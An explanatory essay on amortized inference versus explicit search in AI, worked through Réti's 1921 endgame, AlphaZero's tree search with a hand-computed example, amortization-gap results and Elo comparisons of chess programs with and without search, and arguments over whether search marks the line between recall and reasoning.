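# Amortized inference, explicit search and the line between recall and reasoning

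## Two ways to reach an answer

Amortized inference and explicit search are two ways for a program or a person to reach an answer. In amortized inference, the program learns a mapping from questions to answers during training and uses it to answer new questions, so it does the work of finding answers only once. In explicit search, the program generates several candidate answers to the current question, compares them and chooses among them. This distinction resembles the older one between recall and reasoning, where recall means producing an answer, or a ready-made procedure, that earlier learning already fixed. A trained network can instantly answer questions it has never been given. Such answers look like recall because they are instant, but it is not obvious what the network would be recalling.

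A chess endgame that the grandmaster Richard Réti published in 1921 shows both ways to reach an answer. White has a king on h8 and a pawn on c6, and Black has a king on a6 and a pawn on h5. White moves first and needs a draw. At a glance, experience of pawn races suggests that White is lost, because the white king looks too far behind to stop the black pawn from becoming a queen, and the black king is two steps from White's pawn.

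Calculation gives a different answer. White has only four legal moves. Pushing the pawn fails because the black king catches it. Moving the king to g7 draws, though it looks pointless. Suppose the black pawn advances to h4 and the white king continues to f6. If the black pawn advances again, the white king reaches its own pawn in time, both sides get a queen, and the game is a draw. If Black instead moves the king to b6, the white king goes to e5, Black takes the pawn, and the white king moves to f4, close enough to catch the last pawn. Of the white king's nine shortest routes from h8 to d6, where it would support its pawn, only the one down the diagonal also brings it within reach of Black's pawn.

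For a neural network, the glance is a forward pass, which runs the input through the network's layers once, with a fixed amount of computation. The network does no more computation on Réti's puzzle than on a position where any beginner sees the winning move. A policy network maps the position directly to a probability for each possible next move, of which there are four here. A value network estimates how good the position is without playing it out. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that uses a single network for both jobs. Its value output is the expected result, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. On this scale, the glance at Réti's position corresponds to a value near −1, but the correct value is 0, a draw.

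A machine calculates by looking ahead, computing the consequences of future moves in order to choose the present one. AlphaZero does this with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree, preferring moves that it has seldom tried, that the policy rates as probable and that have led to good values so far. At the edge of the tree, the network evaluates a new position, and the search adds that value to the averages for the moves that led there. When time runs out, the program chooses its move based on how often the search visited each one. In chess, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second, so a minute of search covers nearly five million positions, while the glance covers one. All of this is test-time compute, computation spent on a question after training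 is finished.

Search also needs a verifier, something that tells good candidate answers from bad ones. This can be the rules of a game, a proof checker, a unit test that runs code and inspects the output, or a trained scoring model. In Réti's position the rules are nearly enough, because the main line ends with two bare kings and neither side can win from there. In most positions no line gets that far, so the search has to rely on a value network, which judges each position at a glance.

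A language model can also take either route. It can name a move at once, or it can first write out what happens if the king goes to g7 and the pawn advances. The text it writes before its final answer is its chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a correct, checkable answer. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, the DatologyAI team (2026) call test-time compute "un-amortized inference" because the model must deliberate again for every query. They cite estimates that the average output of reasoning models grows about fivefold a year. A simpler kind of search samples several answers from the model and uses a verifier to choose one. Researchers measure its potential with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers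 is correct.

### Where the term comes from

In computing, to amortize means to spread the work of a computation over many uses. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces the term to work on Bayesian inference, where the problem is to infer the hidden causes z that might have produced some observed data x. Bayes' rule gives the answer as p(z | x) = p(x, z) / p(x). But p(x) is a sum over every possible combination of causes, and with many hidden variables nobody can compute it exactly. The standard solution is a slow approximation, run from scratch for each new x.

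In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) proposed doing much of the computation in advance. Their algorithms learn, piece by piece, how to step backwards from observations to likely causes, and can then answer a wide range of queries quickly. In *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs*, Ritchie, Horsfall and Goodman describe the general strategy as learning from past inferences so that later ones run faster. The practice is older than its name, and Amos notes that histories of the field often go back to the Helmholtz machine of 1995, which used a network to guess hidden causes directly from data.

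Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, brought the idea into cognitive science. They pointed out that most general-purpose inference algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same query twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones. People, however, do benefit from earlier inferences. For example, most viewers at first cannot make out the Dalmatian in a well-known blotchy picture, but once they have found it, they see it immediately every time they look again. Gershman and Goodman also ran experiments in which people's earlier answers carried over into their answers to later, harder questions.

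They mostly had caching in mind, though, where the mind stores the result of an inference and combines it with other results when a related question comes up. A trained network instead uses weights, adjusted over many training examples, to produce an output for any input of the right form. It has no list of past answers to consult. Both are called amortized inference. Caching is recall almost by definition, but what a trained network does may or may not be recall.

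### The two objectives

Write x for the question, y for a candidate answer, and f(y; x) for the score that y earns on question x. Direct optimization solves each question separately:

y∗(x) = argmax over y of f(y; x)

where argmax means "the y that makes the score largest". In Réti's endgame x is the position, y is one of four moves, and f is the result when both sides play perfectly afterwards. Three of the moves score −1. The king move to g7 scores 0, so it is y∗(x).

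Amortized optimization looks for a single function g that does well on average over all the questions likely to come up:

choose g to maximize the average of f(g(x); x) over questions x drawn from p(x); then answer with y = g(x)

The maximization now runs over functions and happens during training. When a question arrives, all that remains is to evaluate g. (Amos minimizes a cost where these formulas maximize a score, and works with answers made of real numbers, such as the torques for a robot's joints. The idea carries over to chess moves.)

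There are two ways to fit g. If f is easy to compute, training can score g's own answers and adjust the weights to raise the score. If solutions y∗(x) to many questions are already known, training can instead push g(x) towards them. When those solutions come from a slower or larger system, the second method is a case of distillation, which trains a network to reproduce that system's outputs directly. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, distilled the chess engine Stockfish this way. Without explicit search, their largest network reached an Elo rating of 2895 in fast games against people. (Elo measures playing strength; a 400-point lead means an expected score of about ten to one.) The separation from search is not entirely clean, because the network scores each legal move and the program plays the highest-scoring one, so it still compares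 candidates one move deep.

Amos separates two kinds of amortized method. A fully amortized model maps x to an answer and never consults f once training is over. A policy network that simply plays its most probable move is one. A semi-amortized model does consult f, typically over several rounds. The textbook version starts from a learned guess and improves it by small steps:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + α ∇f(yₜ₋₁; x), for t = 1, …, K

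Here ∇f points in the direction that raises the score fastest, and α sets the step size. With K = 0, the method is fully amortized again.

Pan, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *Memory–Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization*, calculated how much preparation one such step replaces in a simple system. The system stores the exact solutions to M problems, retrieves the solution to the problem nearest the new one, and then takes K steps of gradient descent. For well-behaved bowl-shaped problems, the number of stored solutions needed for a given accuracy shrinks in proportion to ρ^(Kd), where ρ is the factor by which a step reduces the remaining error and d is the number of parameters that describe a problem. With ρ = ½ and d = 3, each extra step cuts the required memory eightfold, and ten steps cut it by a factor of about a billion. For flatter problems, more memory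 does not help at all once K passes a threshold.

At K = 0 this system is pure recall. It looks up the nearest old answer, so it needs a very large number of stored answers to be accurate. A network can do better than a lookup table if the solutions follow a pattern it can learn, but whether they do depends on the problem.

### What one shared mapping loses

Since g has to serve every question, it will usually be a little wrong on each. The loss on a given question is the amortization gap:

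gap(x) = f(y∗(x); x) − f(g(x); x)

It can never be negative, because y∗(x) is by definition the best answer available.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured it. A variational autoencoder is a network that learns to describe each image by a few hidden numbers and to rebuild the image from them. One part of it, the encoder, looks at an image and outputs a probability distribution q over those hidden numbers. The score L[q] is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the image, and the shortfall splits into two parts:

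log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q∗]) + (L[q∗] − L[q])

The first bracket is the approximation gap, which arises because q is restricted to a simple family of distributions and even the best member, q∗, does not quite fit. The second is the amortization gap, which Cremer and colleagues measured by optimizing q separately for each image and comparing the result with the encoder's instant output.

The amortization gap, the loss due to the shared mapping, was larger for harder images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the approximation gap was 1.43 nats and the amortization gap was 1.34 (a nat is the unit of natural-log probability). On Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing, the approximation gap was 3.06 and the amortization gap was 4.22. On a reduced version of CIFAR-10, photographs of animals and vehicles, amortization accounted for 37.47 of 52.22 nats. A larger encoder reduced the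 amortization gap to 1.11 on MNIST and 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST.

These figures come from images in the training set. The encoder had a gap even on these images, which it had processed many times, whereas a table of stored optimal answers would have none. This means the encoder was applying a compressed general rule. That is evidence against thinking of amortized inference as a large memory of past answers, though training still fixed the rule in advance.

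### When training pays for itself

The reason to accept the gap is speed. Amos found that the MNIST autoencoder's encoder handled a batch of 1,024 images in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving the same problems from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. By his count, the encoder was roughly 25,000 times faster. For a simulated humanoid robot, the learned policy was about 1,000 times faster than optimizing each action.

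Those ratios leave out the cost of training. Suppose that search takes 10 seconds per question, a forward pass takes 0.01 seconds, and training takes 1,000,000 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. After N questions search has cost 10N seconds and the amortized route 1,000,000 + 0.01N. The two are equal when

N = 1,000,000 / (10 − 0.01) ≈ 100,100

Below that number, training takes more time than it saves. For a million questions, search takes about 116 days and the amortized route about 12. Making the forward pass ten times faster barely lowers the break-even point, to about 100,010 questions, because nearly all the time saved comes from avoiding searches.

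This calculation holds only if the two answers are equally good, and because of the amortization gap they often are not. Amos describes a partial remedy for problems whose answers are quick to check, which is to verify each instant answer and use the slow solver for the ones that fail. If a fifth of the answers fail and checking takes almost no time, the average saving drops from 9.99 to 7.99 seconds and the break-even point rises to about 125,000 questions. Generating the training examples can also take a lot of computing time. Ruoss and colleagues' 15 billion move evaluations took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish running on its own, before any network had learned from them.

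Amos acknowledges that in many settings, learning the model takes more computation than solving the original problems would have. Amortization works best when the questions cover a narrow range and the solutions change smoothly from one question to the next.

### Direct and amortized optimization compared

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge argues that the two kinds of optimizer differ in how they improve and where they fail, as well as in how much computation they need. Millidge wrote the essay for AI safety researchers, but most of the contrast applies outside that field.

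Direct and amortized optimizers use extra compute differently. A direct optimizer searches more widely or deeply, and with unlimited compute it would find the best answer. In practice, it is limited by how fast the search tree grows. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead (counting both sides) means searching about 810,000 positions. At AlphaZero's speed of 80,000 positions a second, that takes about ten seconds, and looking six moves ahead takes about two and a half hours. An amortized optimizer uses extra compute to fit its training data more closely, and Millidge expects the returns to diminish along the same power-law curves as in other generative models. It can do no better than the best possible summary of its data, which may not contain the right answer. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100. A model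 that fits today's internet more closely would better imitate what people now would guess such a book contains.

A reader commenting on the essay fairly objects that the extra compute could go into producing new data instead. AlphaZero does this by learning from games it plays against itself. Millidge's ceiling therefore holds for a fixed collection of examples, but is much less restrictive when a program can generate and check its own examples.

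The contrast is sharper far from the training data. A direct optimizer needs only the rules and a way to score outcomes, so it doesn't matter whether anyone has seen a similar position before. Its behaviour can also differ without limit from anything it did earlier. An amortized optimizer depends entirely on how well its network generalizes, and Millidge doubts that current networks generalize arbitrarily far. In Réti's endgame, for example, it takes a few moves of calculation to discover that the pattern "king too far from pawn", which is right in most pawn races, is wrong.

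Pure search has problems too. Millidge lists very large or continuous sets of actions, randomness, and hidden information, all of which make the search tree unmanageable. Search also needs a reliable f, which often doesn't exist outside games and formal proofs. If f is a learned estimate, an extensive search may find the places where the estimate is wrong. Amos warns that in robot control, directly optimizing a learned value function can produce actions that score very highly but perform badly on the real system.

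This is why most strong systems combine the two. A policy network narrows the search tree. If it leaves 3 plausible moves out of 30 at each step, looking ten moves ahead means evaluating about 59,000 positions, which takes AlphaZero less than a second. A value network shortens the tree by estimating the game's outcome, so the search doesn't have to play to the end. Millidge cites AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor in the board game Go, and EfficientZero as examples, and sees something similar in people, who act on habit when a task is familiar and plan when it is new and they have the energy. The combination still has the network's blind spots, since the search may never try a move that the policy network rates as negligible. The network supplies candidate moves and evaluates positions, while the search compares the options, and some writers locate reasoning in that comparison.

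## The proposal that reasoning begins where search begins

The proposal is that a system reasons when it reaches its answer by explicit search, and recalls when it answers at once. In Réti's endgame, a player who glances at the board and concludes that White is lost is recalling how pawn races usually end, while a player who works through the king moves is reasoning. The distinction depends only on the process, so an instant move would be recall even if it were brilliant, and a calculation would be reasoning even if it were clumsy and mistaken. Several authors hold similar views, though they draw the line in different places.

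### Who holds a version of it

The oldest version of this proposal in computer science is the heuristic search hypothesis. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon proposed that computers and minds solve problems by generating possible solutions and modifying them until one passes a test. They held that someone has a problem when they have a test for solutions but can't immediately produce one that passes. For instance, anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate, but no known procedure produces winning moves directly, so players have to generate moves and evaluate them.

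Newell and Simon did not think that more search meant more intelligence. To solve 5X + 3 = 2X + 15, a poor solver tries one number after another, while a better one subtracts 2X from both sides, subtracts 3, divides by 3, and arrives at X = 4 without a wrong step. They still called the better method search, with a tree that has a single branch. They also observed that chess grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, and estimated that master-level play relies on around 50,000 board patterns. So their hypothesis supports only half of the proposal. Search is how a system copes when its knowledge runs out, but much of its intelligence lies in the knowledge that keeps the search short.

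*Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence* (Cotton-Barratt, 2025) borrows two terms from psychology. Crystallized intelligence is the performance a system reaches with only a small amount of thinking, such as one forward pass. Fluid intelligence is the improvement over that baseline when the system uses its full capacity for thought, including both its available computation and its algorithms for using it. Multiplication tables and bullet chess, in which each player has a minute or two for the whole game, depend mainly on crystallized intelligence. Slower chess and proving new theorems depend more on fluid intelligence. In the Go program AlphaGo, the policy network's play shows crystallized intelligence, and the improvement from Monte Carlo tree search shows fluid intelligence.

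Because fluid intelligence is a difference between two scores, it can shrink while a system gets better. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Feng and colleagues used tree search to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. Before training, the model solved 41.4% of a set of school maths problems when it wrote out one solution, and 51.9% with search. After training, it solved 47.9% and 56.5%. With the single solution as the baseline, fluid intelligence fell from 10.5 points to 8.6.

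Cotton-Barratt's definition doesn't require comparing alternatives either. A system that calls its network repeatedly to extend one line of working has fluid intelligence if the extra steps help. Cotton-Barratt admits that the two kinds of intelligence are hard to separate cleanly, because thinking depends on concepts and rules of thumb the thinker already has.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how well systems adapt to unfamiliar tasks, took a harder line in December 2024. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, he wrote that language models store many small programs and, given a task, fetch and run the one that matches, without fluid intelligence. He made an exception for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, Chollet describes o3 as searching through possible chains of thought, each a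 program in ordinary language, guided by the underlying language model.

Xiang and colleagues use written mathematics to locate the boundary between recall and reasoning. Textbook solutions in school algebra follow the steps someone would take to find them, but solutions to hard problems usually don't. Their example, from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns a line that rotates about one point of a set until it meets another, which then becomes the pivot. The solution takes a few sentences and requires no prior knowledge, yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants found one. Most tried standard tools that led nowhere, while the successful ones experimented with the geometry. The published proof leaves out these attempts, so a model trained on such proofs sees the result of the search but not the search itself. Xiang and colleagues conclude that hard reasoning consists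 of exploration and verification, whereas a network can learn routine steps directly. They expect the boundary to shift as larger and better-trained models absorb more of the search.

### Memorization, comprehension and reasoning

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define reasoning as search and contrast it with two other things. One is memorization, the near-exact reproduction of text a model has seen, which typically works only if the wording changes little. Their example is a question asking for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, since nobody can derive the label "appeal to ignorance" from the question.

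Comprehension uses learned associations that still hold when the wording changes. A model asked where Sammy should go to be where the people are can pick "populated areas" from the association alone. Reasoning is the search for a chain of intermediate concepts that connects the question to the answer. An example is a multiple-choice question about the flaw in a study of early schooling. Nwadike and colleagues say this question makes the reader try out several interpretations.

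The proposal allows the same question to fall into different categories for different models. A model that has seen three school maths problems of some type may have to reason about the fourth. After 10,000, it may need only comprehension, which the proposal compares to muscle memory.

Their formal argument begins with a process that moves through a series of states:

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁), stopping at the first k for which H(x, sₖ) = 1

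Here x is the question, each f is a step, and H tests whether the process has reached its goal. In a maze, the state could be the current position and the passages already tried, and H would check for the exit. Both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop must depend on the states along the way, so a program that always applies the same three steps in the same order doesn't qualify.

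A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot keep taking steps until it reaches the goal. Nwadike and colleagues rely on results by Merrill and Sabharwal about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In a single pass, a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of simple threshold gates can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, regardless of input length. Many searches need more successive steps as the input grows, and complexity theorists don't expect these searches to be in TC⁰.

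The model can get around the limit by writing down a partial result, reading it back and continuing. In an idealized setting, a transformer that writes t(n) tokens for an input of length n can carry out any computation that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do in t(n) steps. A chain of thought fixed at, say, five steps therefore isn't search in this sense either.

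The theorem applies to a single network that must handle inputs of every length. For mazes of any one size, a large enough network could store all the answers, so we cannot conclude from the theorem that a particular instant answer was recall. The theorem does suggest that a network that answers in one pass will start to fail as such problems grow. Experiments by Lehnert and colleagues, which Xiang and colleagues discuss, are consistent with this prediction. On small mazes, a model trained to output the route directly did about as well as smaller models trained to write out a search first, but it fell further behind as the mazes grew.

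Nwadike and colleagues prefer written steps because outsiders can inspect them, but accept that reasoning can also happen internally. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a possible example of internal reasoning, in which a model runs its layers in a loop and, in 32% of instances, switches from one favoured answer to another without writing anything down.

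### What Descartes and Locke add

Nwadike and colleagues trace the idea that reasoning differs from immediate understanding to Descartes and Locke. In *Rules For The Direction of The Mind*, Descartes separates intuition, a clear grasp of something simple, from deduction, in which the mind moves along a chain of such grasps. He adds that remembering every proof others have given does not make people mathematicians unless they can also solve new problems themselves. The word "search" comes from Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). In the chapter *Of the Degrees of our Knowledge*, Locke uses the example of learning that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. The mind cannot see this directly, so it finds other angles that are equal to both and discovers the agreement "which it searches; and this is that which we call reasoning".

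However, neither philosopher fits the proposal well, because both connect memory with deduction rather than with immediate insight. Locke says the mind sees that three is more than two as the eye sees light, without using memory. Descartes says that deduction gets its certainty from memory, because nobody can keep a long chain of steps in view all at once, and Locke thinks long proofs are less secure for the same reason.

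Descartes also defines deduction by its succession of steps, with no mention of alternatives. The closest thing to explicit search in his *Rules* is his advice to put the possible arrangements of letters in order when making anagrams, so as never to try one twice. He regards this as child's play. Locke does discuss the discovery of a proof, but he distinguishes "sagacity", which is finding the intermediate ideas, from "illation", which is seeing how they connect. A student who understands someone else's proof uses illation without having searched for anything.

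### The argument in premises

Put as a deduction, the case for the proposal has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training fixed every instant answer before the question came.
2. To produce what training fixed is to recall it.
3. Search settles something that was still open when the question came.
4. Therefore the line between amortized inference and explicit search is the line between recall and reasoning.

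Premise 1 is ambiguous. If "fixed" means determined, it is true of any network without randomness, since the weights determine an output for every possible input. But search can also be determined in advance, so premise 3 fails. Once trained, AlphaZero always chooses the same move in a given position if it runs a set number of simulations without randomness. If "fixed" means already worked out, premise 3 is not threatened, but premise 1 is doubtful because the network computes its output for a new position only when that position comes up. Evidence that a single pass computes the consequences of the move under consideration would refute premise 1 in this second sense.

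A network that had learned a general rule and applied it correctly to questions unlike any in its training would be a counterexample to premise 2. Nwadike and colleagues in effect reject the premise, since what they call comprehension is instant but isn't memorization. A defender can answer, following Chollet, that applying a learned rule is also recall, because it is just running a stored program. But Monte Carlo tree search is also a stored program, which programmers wrote before the game began, so by that standard AlphaZero is recalling even while it searches.

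Premise 3 fails when the search only confirms what the first pass found. *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* (2026) describes a puzzle solver that was designed around search but whose accuracy doesn't depend on it, because one pass already produces the whole solution.

Another, much older objection, from Plato's *Meno*, is that nobody can look for something they don't know, or recognise it when they find it. Plato answered that discovery is recollection of what the soul knew before birth, which would make all reasoning recall. Newell and Simon reply that a person can have a test for a solution without having the solution. The rules of chess made Réti's endgame a draw long before anyone studied it, but searching lets a player see which move is right.

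Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if whatever isn't recall is reasoning and every answer comes either instantly or by search. The first assumption is debatable, because a thief who tries every combination on a bicycle lock isn't recalling the answer but may not be reasoning either.

### Three contrasts in one

The proposal treats three differences between a glance and a search as one: when the system does the work, whether it compares alternatives, and whether it checks the result. The three coincide in Réti's endgame, where the player who calculates works on the spot, weighs several moves and sees how each line ends, but in many ordinary tasks one can occur without the others.

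Most adults asked for 7 × 8 answer 56 from a memorized multiplication table. They learned the answer years ago, consider no other number, and don't check the result, so this is recall by any of the three standards.

Now divide 3,157 by 7 by long division. Seven goes into 31 four times with 3 left over, into 35 exactly five times, and into 7 once, which gives 451. Almost all the work specific to this sum happens after the question arrives, but at no point does one candidate answer compete with another. There is no check unless the person multiplies 451 by 7 and gets 3,157 back. (With a divisor like 38, people often guess a digit, find it too large and try a smaller one, which brings a little search into the routine.)

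A person in an unfamiliar maze works out the route on the spot by trying different passages and comparing them, and knows on reaching the exit that the route was right. A week later, the same person may walk the route from memory. They no longer compare passages, but reaching the exit still confirms the route.

A system can also compare answers without checking them. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, describe one such method, self-consistency, which samples many answers from a language model and takes the most common one. Checking can also happen during training, long before the question is asked. They say that when training rewards answers a verifier has accepted, it compiles the verifier's signal into the model.

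| Case | Most of the work comes after the question | Compares alternatives | Checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 from the multiplication table | no | no | no |
| 3,157 ÷ 7 by long division | yes | no | no |
| The same division, multiplied back | yes | no | yes |
| Most common of many sampled answers | yes | yes | no |
| First trip through a maze | yes | yes | yes |
| The same maze from memory | no | no | yes |

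The definitions also give different results for long division. Under Cotton-Barratt's definition, it shows fluid intelligence because the steps improve on an instant guess. It also satisfies the formula of Nwadike and colleagues, since each step works on the remainder from the last and the process stops when the digits run out. For Newell and Simon, it would be a search with one branch, like the equation. On Chollet's account, it is a stored program that a person retrieves and runs.

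If search means comparing candidates, long division counts as recall under the proposal, and so does every proof that a student follows line by line. The only good reason to count them as recall is that the procedure was learned in advance, and that reason applies just as well to tree search. If reasoning instead begins wherever a system works through steps specific to the question, long division counts as reasoning, but search no longer marks the boundary. The ambiguity affects experiments too. When a game program plays better after searching for a minute than when it moves immediately, that result alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from comparing moves and how much from checking where they lead.

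## What search adds to a policy network in board games

Researchers can measure what search contributes to a game program by switching the search off and comparing the strength of the network alone with that of the whole program. The source of the difference depends on the details of the search algorithm, and AlphaZero's is simple enough to work through by hand.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

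For every move in its search tree, AlphaZero stores three numbers. The prior, P, is the probability that the policy gave the move. The visit count, n, is the number of simulations that have gone through it. The value, Q, is the average of the evaluations that those simulations brought back, on the scale from −1 to +1. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score, then does the same in the resulting position, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
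2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree, and a forward pass of the network gives a prior for each legal move there.
3. Evaluation: the same forward pass estimates the value of the position. If the game has ended, the program uses the actual result instead.
4. Backing up: the program adds this value to the average of every move on the path and raises each visit count by one. It flips the sign at each level, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

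The score in the first step is

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(1 + N) / (1 + n(a))

Here a is a move, n(a) is the number of visits to that move, and N is the total for all moves from the same position. The constant c sets how strongly the program favours moves it has hardly tried. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) uses c = 1.5 and a slightly different expression under the square root.

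The first term, Q, is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The second starts out large for moves to which the policy gives high probability, and shrinks each time the program visits them. Because N keeps growing, the score of a rarely visited move rises until the program tries it.

When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. Choosing the highest average would be riskier, since a move with a single lucky evaluation could win. A move collects many visits only if its evaluations hold up. (During training, the program chooses more randomly, and the visit counts become targets for the policy to learn from.)

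### One position by hand

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C. The policy gives them priors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so without search the program would play A. Every visit to A returns a value of 0.1, every visit to B returns 0.6, and every visit to C would return −0.2. In this example, c = 1, and Q is 0 for a move the program has not visited.

At first all the Q values are 0 and the scores equal the priors, so the first simulation goes to A, as do the next two. Before the fourth, N is 3 and the square root of N + 1 is 2. Move A now scores 0.1 + 0.70 × 2/4 = 0.45, while B, still unvisited, scores 0 + 0.25 × 2/1 = 0.50. The program tries B, gets a value of 0.6, and keeps going back to it.

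| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move visited | Visits afterwards (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | A | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.07 | A | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.09 | A | 3, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.10 | B | 3, 1, 0 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.11 | B | 3, 2, 0 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.12 | B | 3, 3, 0 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.13 | B | 3, 4, 0 |
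| 8 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.14 | B | 3, 5, 0 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.15 | B | 3, 6, 0 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.16 | B | 3, 7, 0 |

After ten simulations, moves A, B and C have 3, 7 and 0 visits, so the program plays B instead of the network's first choice, A. With only five simulations, it would still have played A. C would not get its first visit until about 150 simulations, so a short search would miss it even if it were the best move.

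Because the values in this example are fixed, a program could have found B without a tree, by evaluating each move once and picking the best. In a real search, each new visit to B reaches a different position, usually further ahead, and the values change. Suppose B is a move that wins a pawn but allows a dangerous reply, a case Braun gives. The first visit returns 0.6 as before, but the second reaches the opponent's reply and returns −0.6, which brings B's average down to 0. From then on A has the higher score every time, and after ten simulations the visits are 8, 2 and 0. The search has gone back to A, the network's first choice, while a program that looked only one move ahead would have chosen B.

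Search also helps by averaging the network's evaluations. Older chess programs use minimax, which assumes that both sides play the best move available and passes a single evaluation up from the bottom of the tree. If the evaluations contain errors, minimax tends to select the largest ones. Silver and colleagues suggest that many of the network's errors cancel out when AlphaZero averages its evaluations. If the errors were independent, averaging 100 evaluations would cut the typical error to a tenth, but errors in neighbouring positions are surely related. So part of what looks like working out consequences may be closer to averaging the same network's evaluations of many similar positions.

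The search also adds exact knowledge of the rules, which the network doesn't have. AlphaZero uses the rules inside the tree to generate the position after each move and to score finished games. The network alone has to estimate where a line of play leads, while the search can compute the resulting position exactly, though it usually still relies on the value network to evaluate that position.

### Playing strength with and without search

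Ruoss and colleagues measured the effect of search in a chess tournament of 22,000 games, with 400 games between each pair of players. They entered three versions of AlphaZero. The first played the policy network's most probable move. The second used only the value network, and the third ran the full search with 400 simulations per move. They did the same with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method.

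*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures for Leela without search, using a network with 191 million parameters. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues set their rating scale by giving Ruoss and colleagues' largest network its old tournament rating of 2299, so the two sets of ratings are roughly comparable.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations |
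|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (2024 tournament) | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela Chess Zero (2026 network) | 2374 | 2466 | not in this test |

Search raises AlphaZero's Elo rating 693 points above that of its policy network alone, and the older Leela's by 566 points. Those gains correspond to expected scores of about 98% and 96% against the policy network alone.

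These ratings apply within a pool of chess programs and don't carry over to other pools. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that Ruoss and colleagues' network is rated almost 600 points lower among engines than in online blitz against people. For the same reason, subtracting the figures in the table from Leela's rating as a complete engine would be misleading. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes 3444 for Leela and 3652 for Stockfish in April 2026, but those ratings come from a computer rating list with different opponents and time limits.

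The gap is far larger in Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, had a rating of 3,055 when it played its network's most probable move and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. The network alone was slightly weaker than the 2015 version of AlphaGo (rated 3,144) that had beaten the European champion. With search, the program was rated more than 300 points above AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against the strongest professionals.

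A lead of 2,130 points would mean odds of roughly 200,000 to one, which no match could confirm, so the exact size of the gap means little. Draws also explain part of the contrast with chess. Strong chess players draw often, which narrows the gaps between their ratings, while a game of Go has a winner.

In Braun's tests of a small AlphaZero-style chess program, more search kept raising the rating, but each tenfold increase added less than the one before. Braun trained the program for two and a half days on eight graphics processors, then tested the finished network against Stockfish 13 with different amounts of search and the same weights. The network alone had a rating of 1,658. With 100 simulations per move it reached 2,456, with 1,000 it reached 2,925, with 10,000 it reached 3,114, and with 100,000 it reached 3,251.

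The first hundred simulations therefore added about 800 points, and the last 90,000 added 137. The testing conditions may explain some of this levelling off, since draws are more common at high ratings and the larger searches ran up to 16 simulations in parallel, which could not use each other's results. But the pattern fits the worked position. A few simulations are enough to show that a first choice is plainly wrong, and after that the search mostly confirms what it has already found.

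### The player that looks one move ahead

The middle column of the table is easy to misread because a program playing with a value network has to try each legal move and pick the one that leaves the opponent worst off. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe this as emulating a search of depth 1 and estimate that it takes about 20 forward passes per move, while the policy needs one.

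So the value-only player already does a shallow explicit search, though people often call such players "searchless". Only the policy column shows what the network can do in a single pass.

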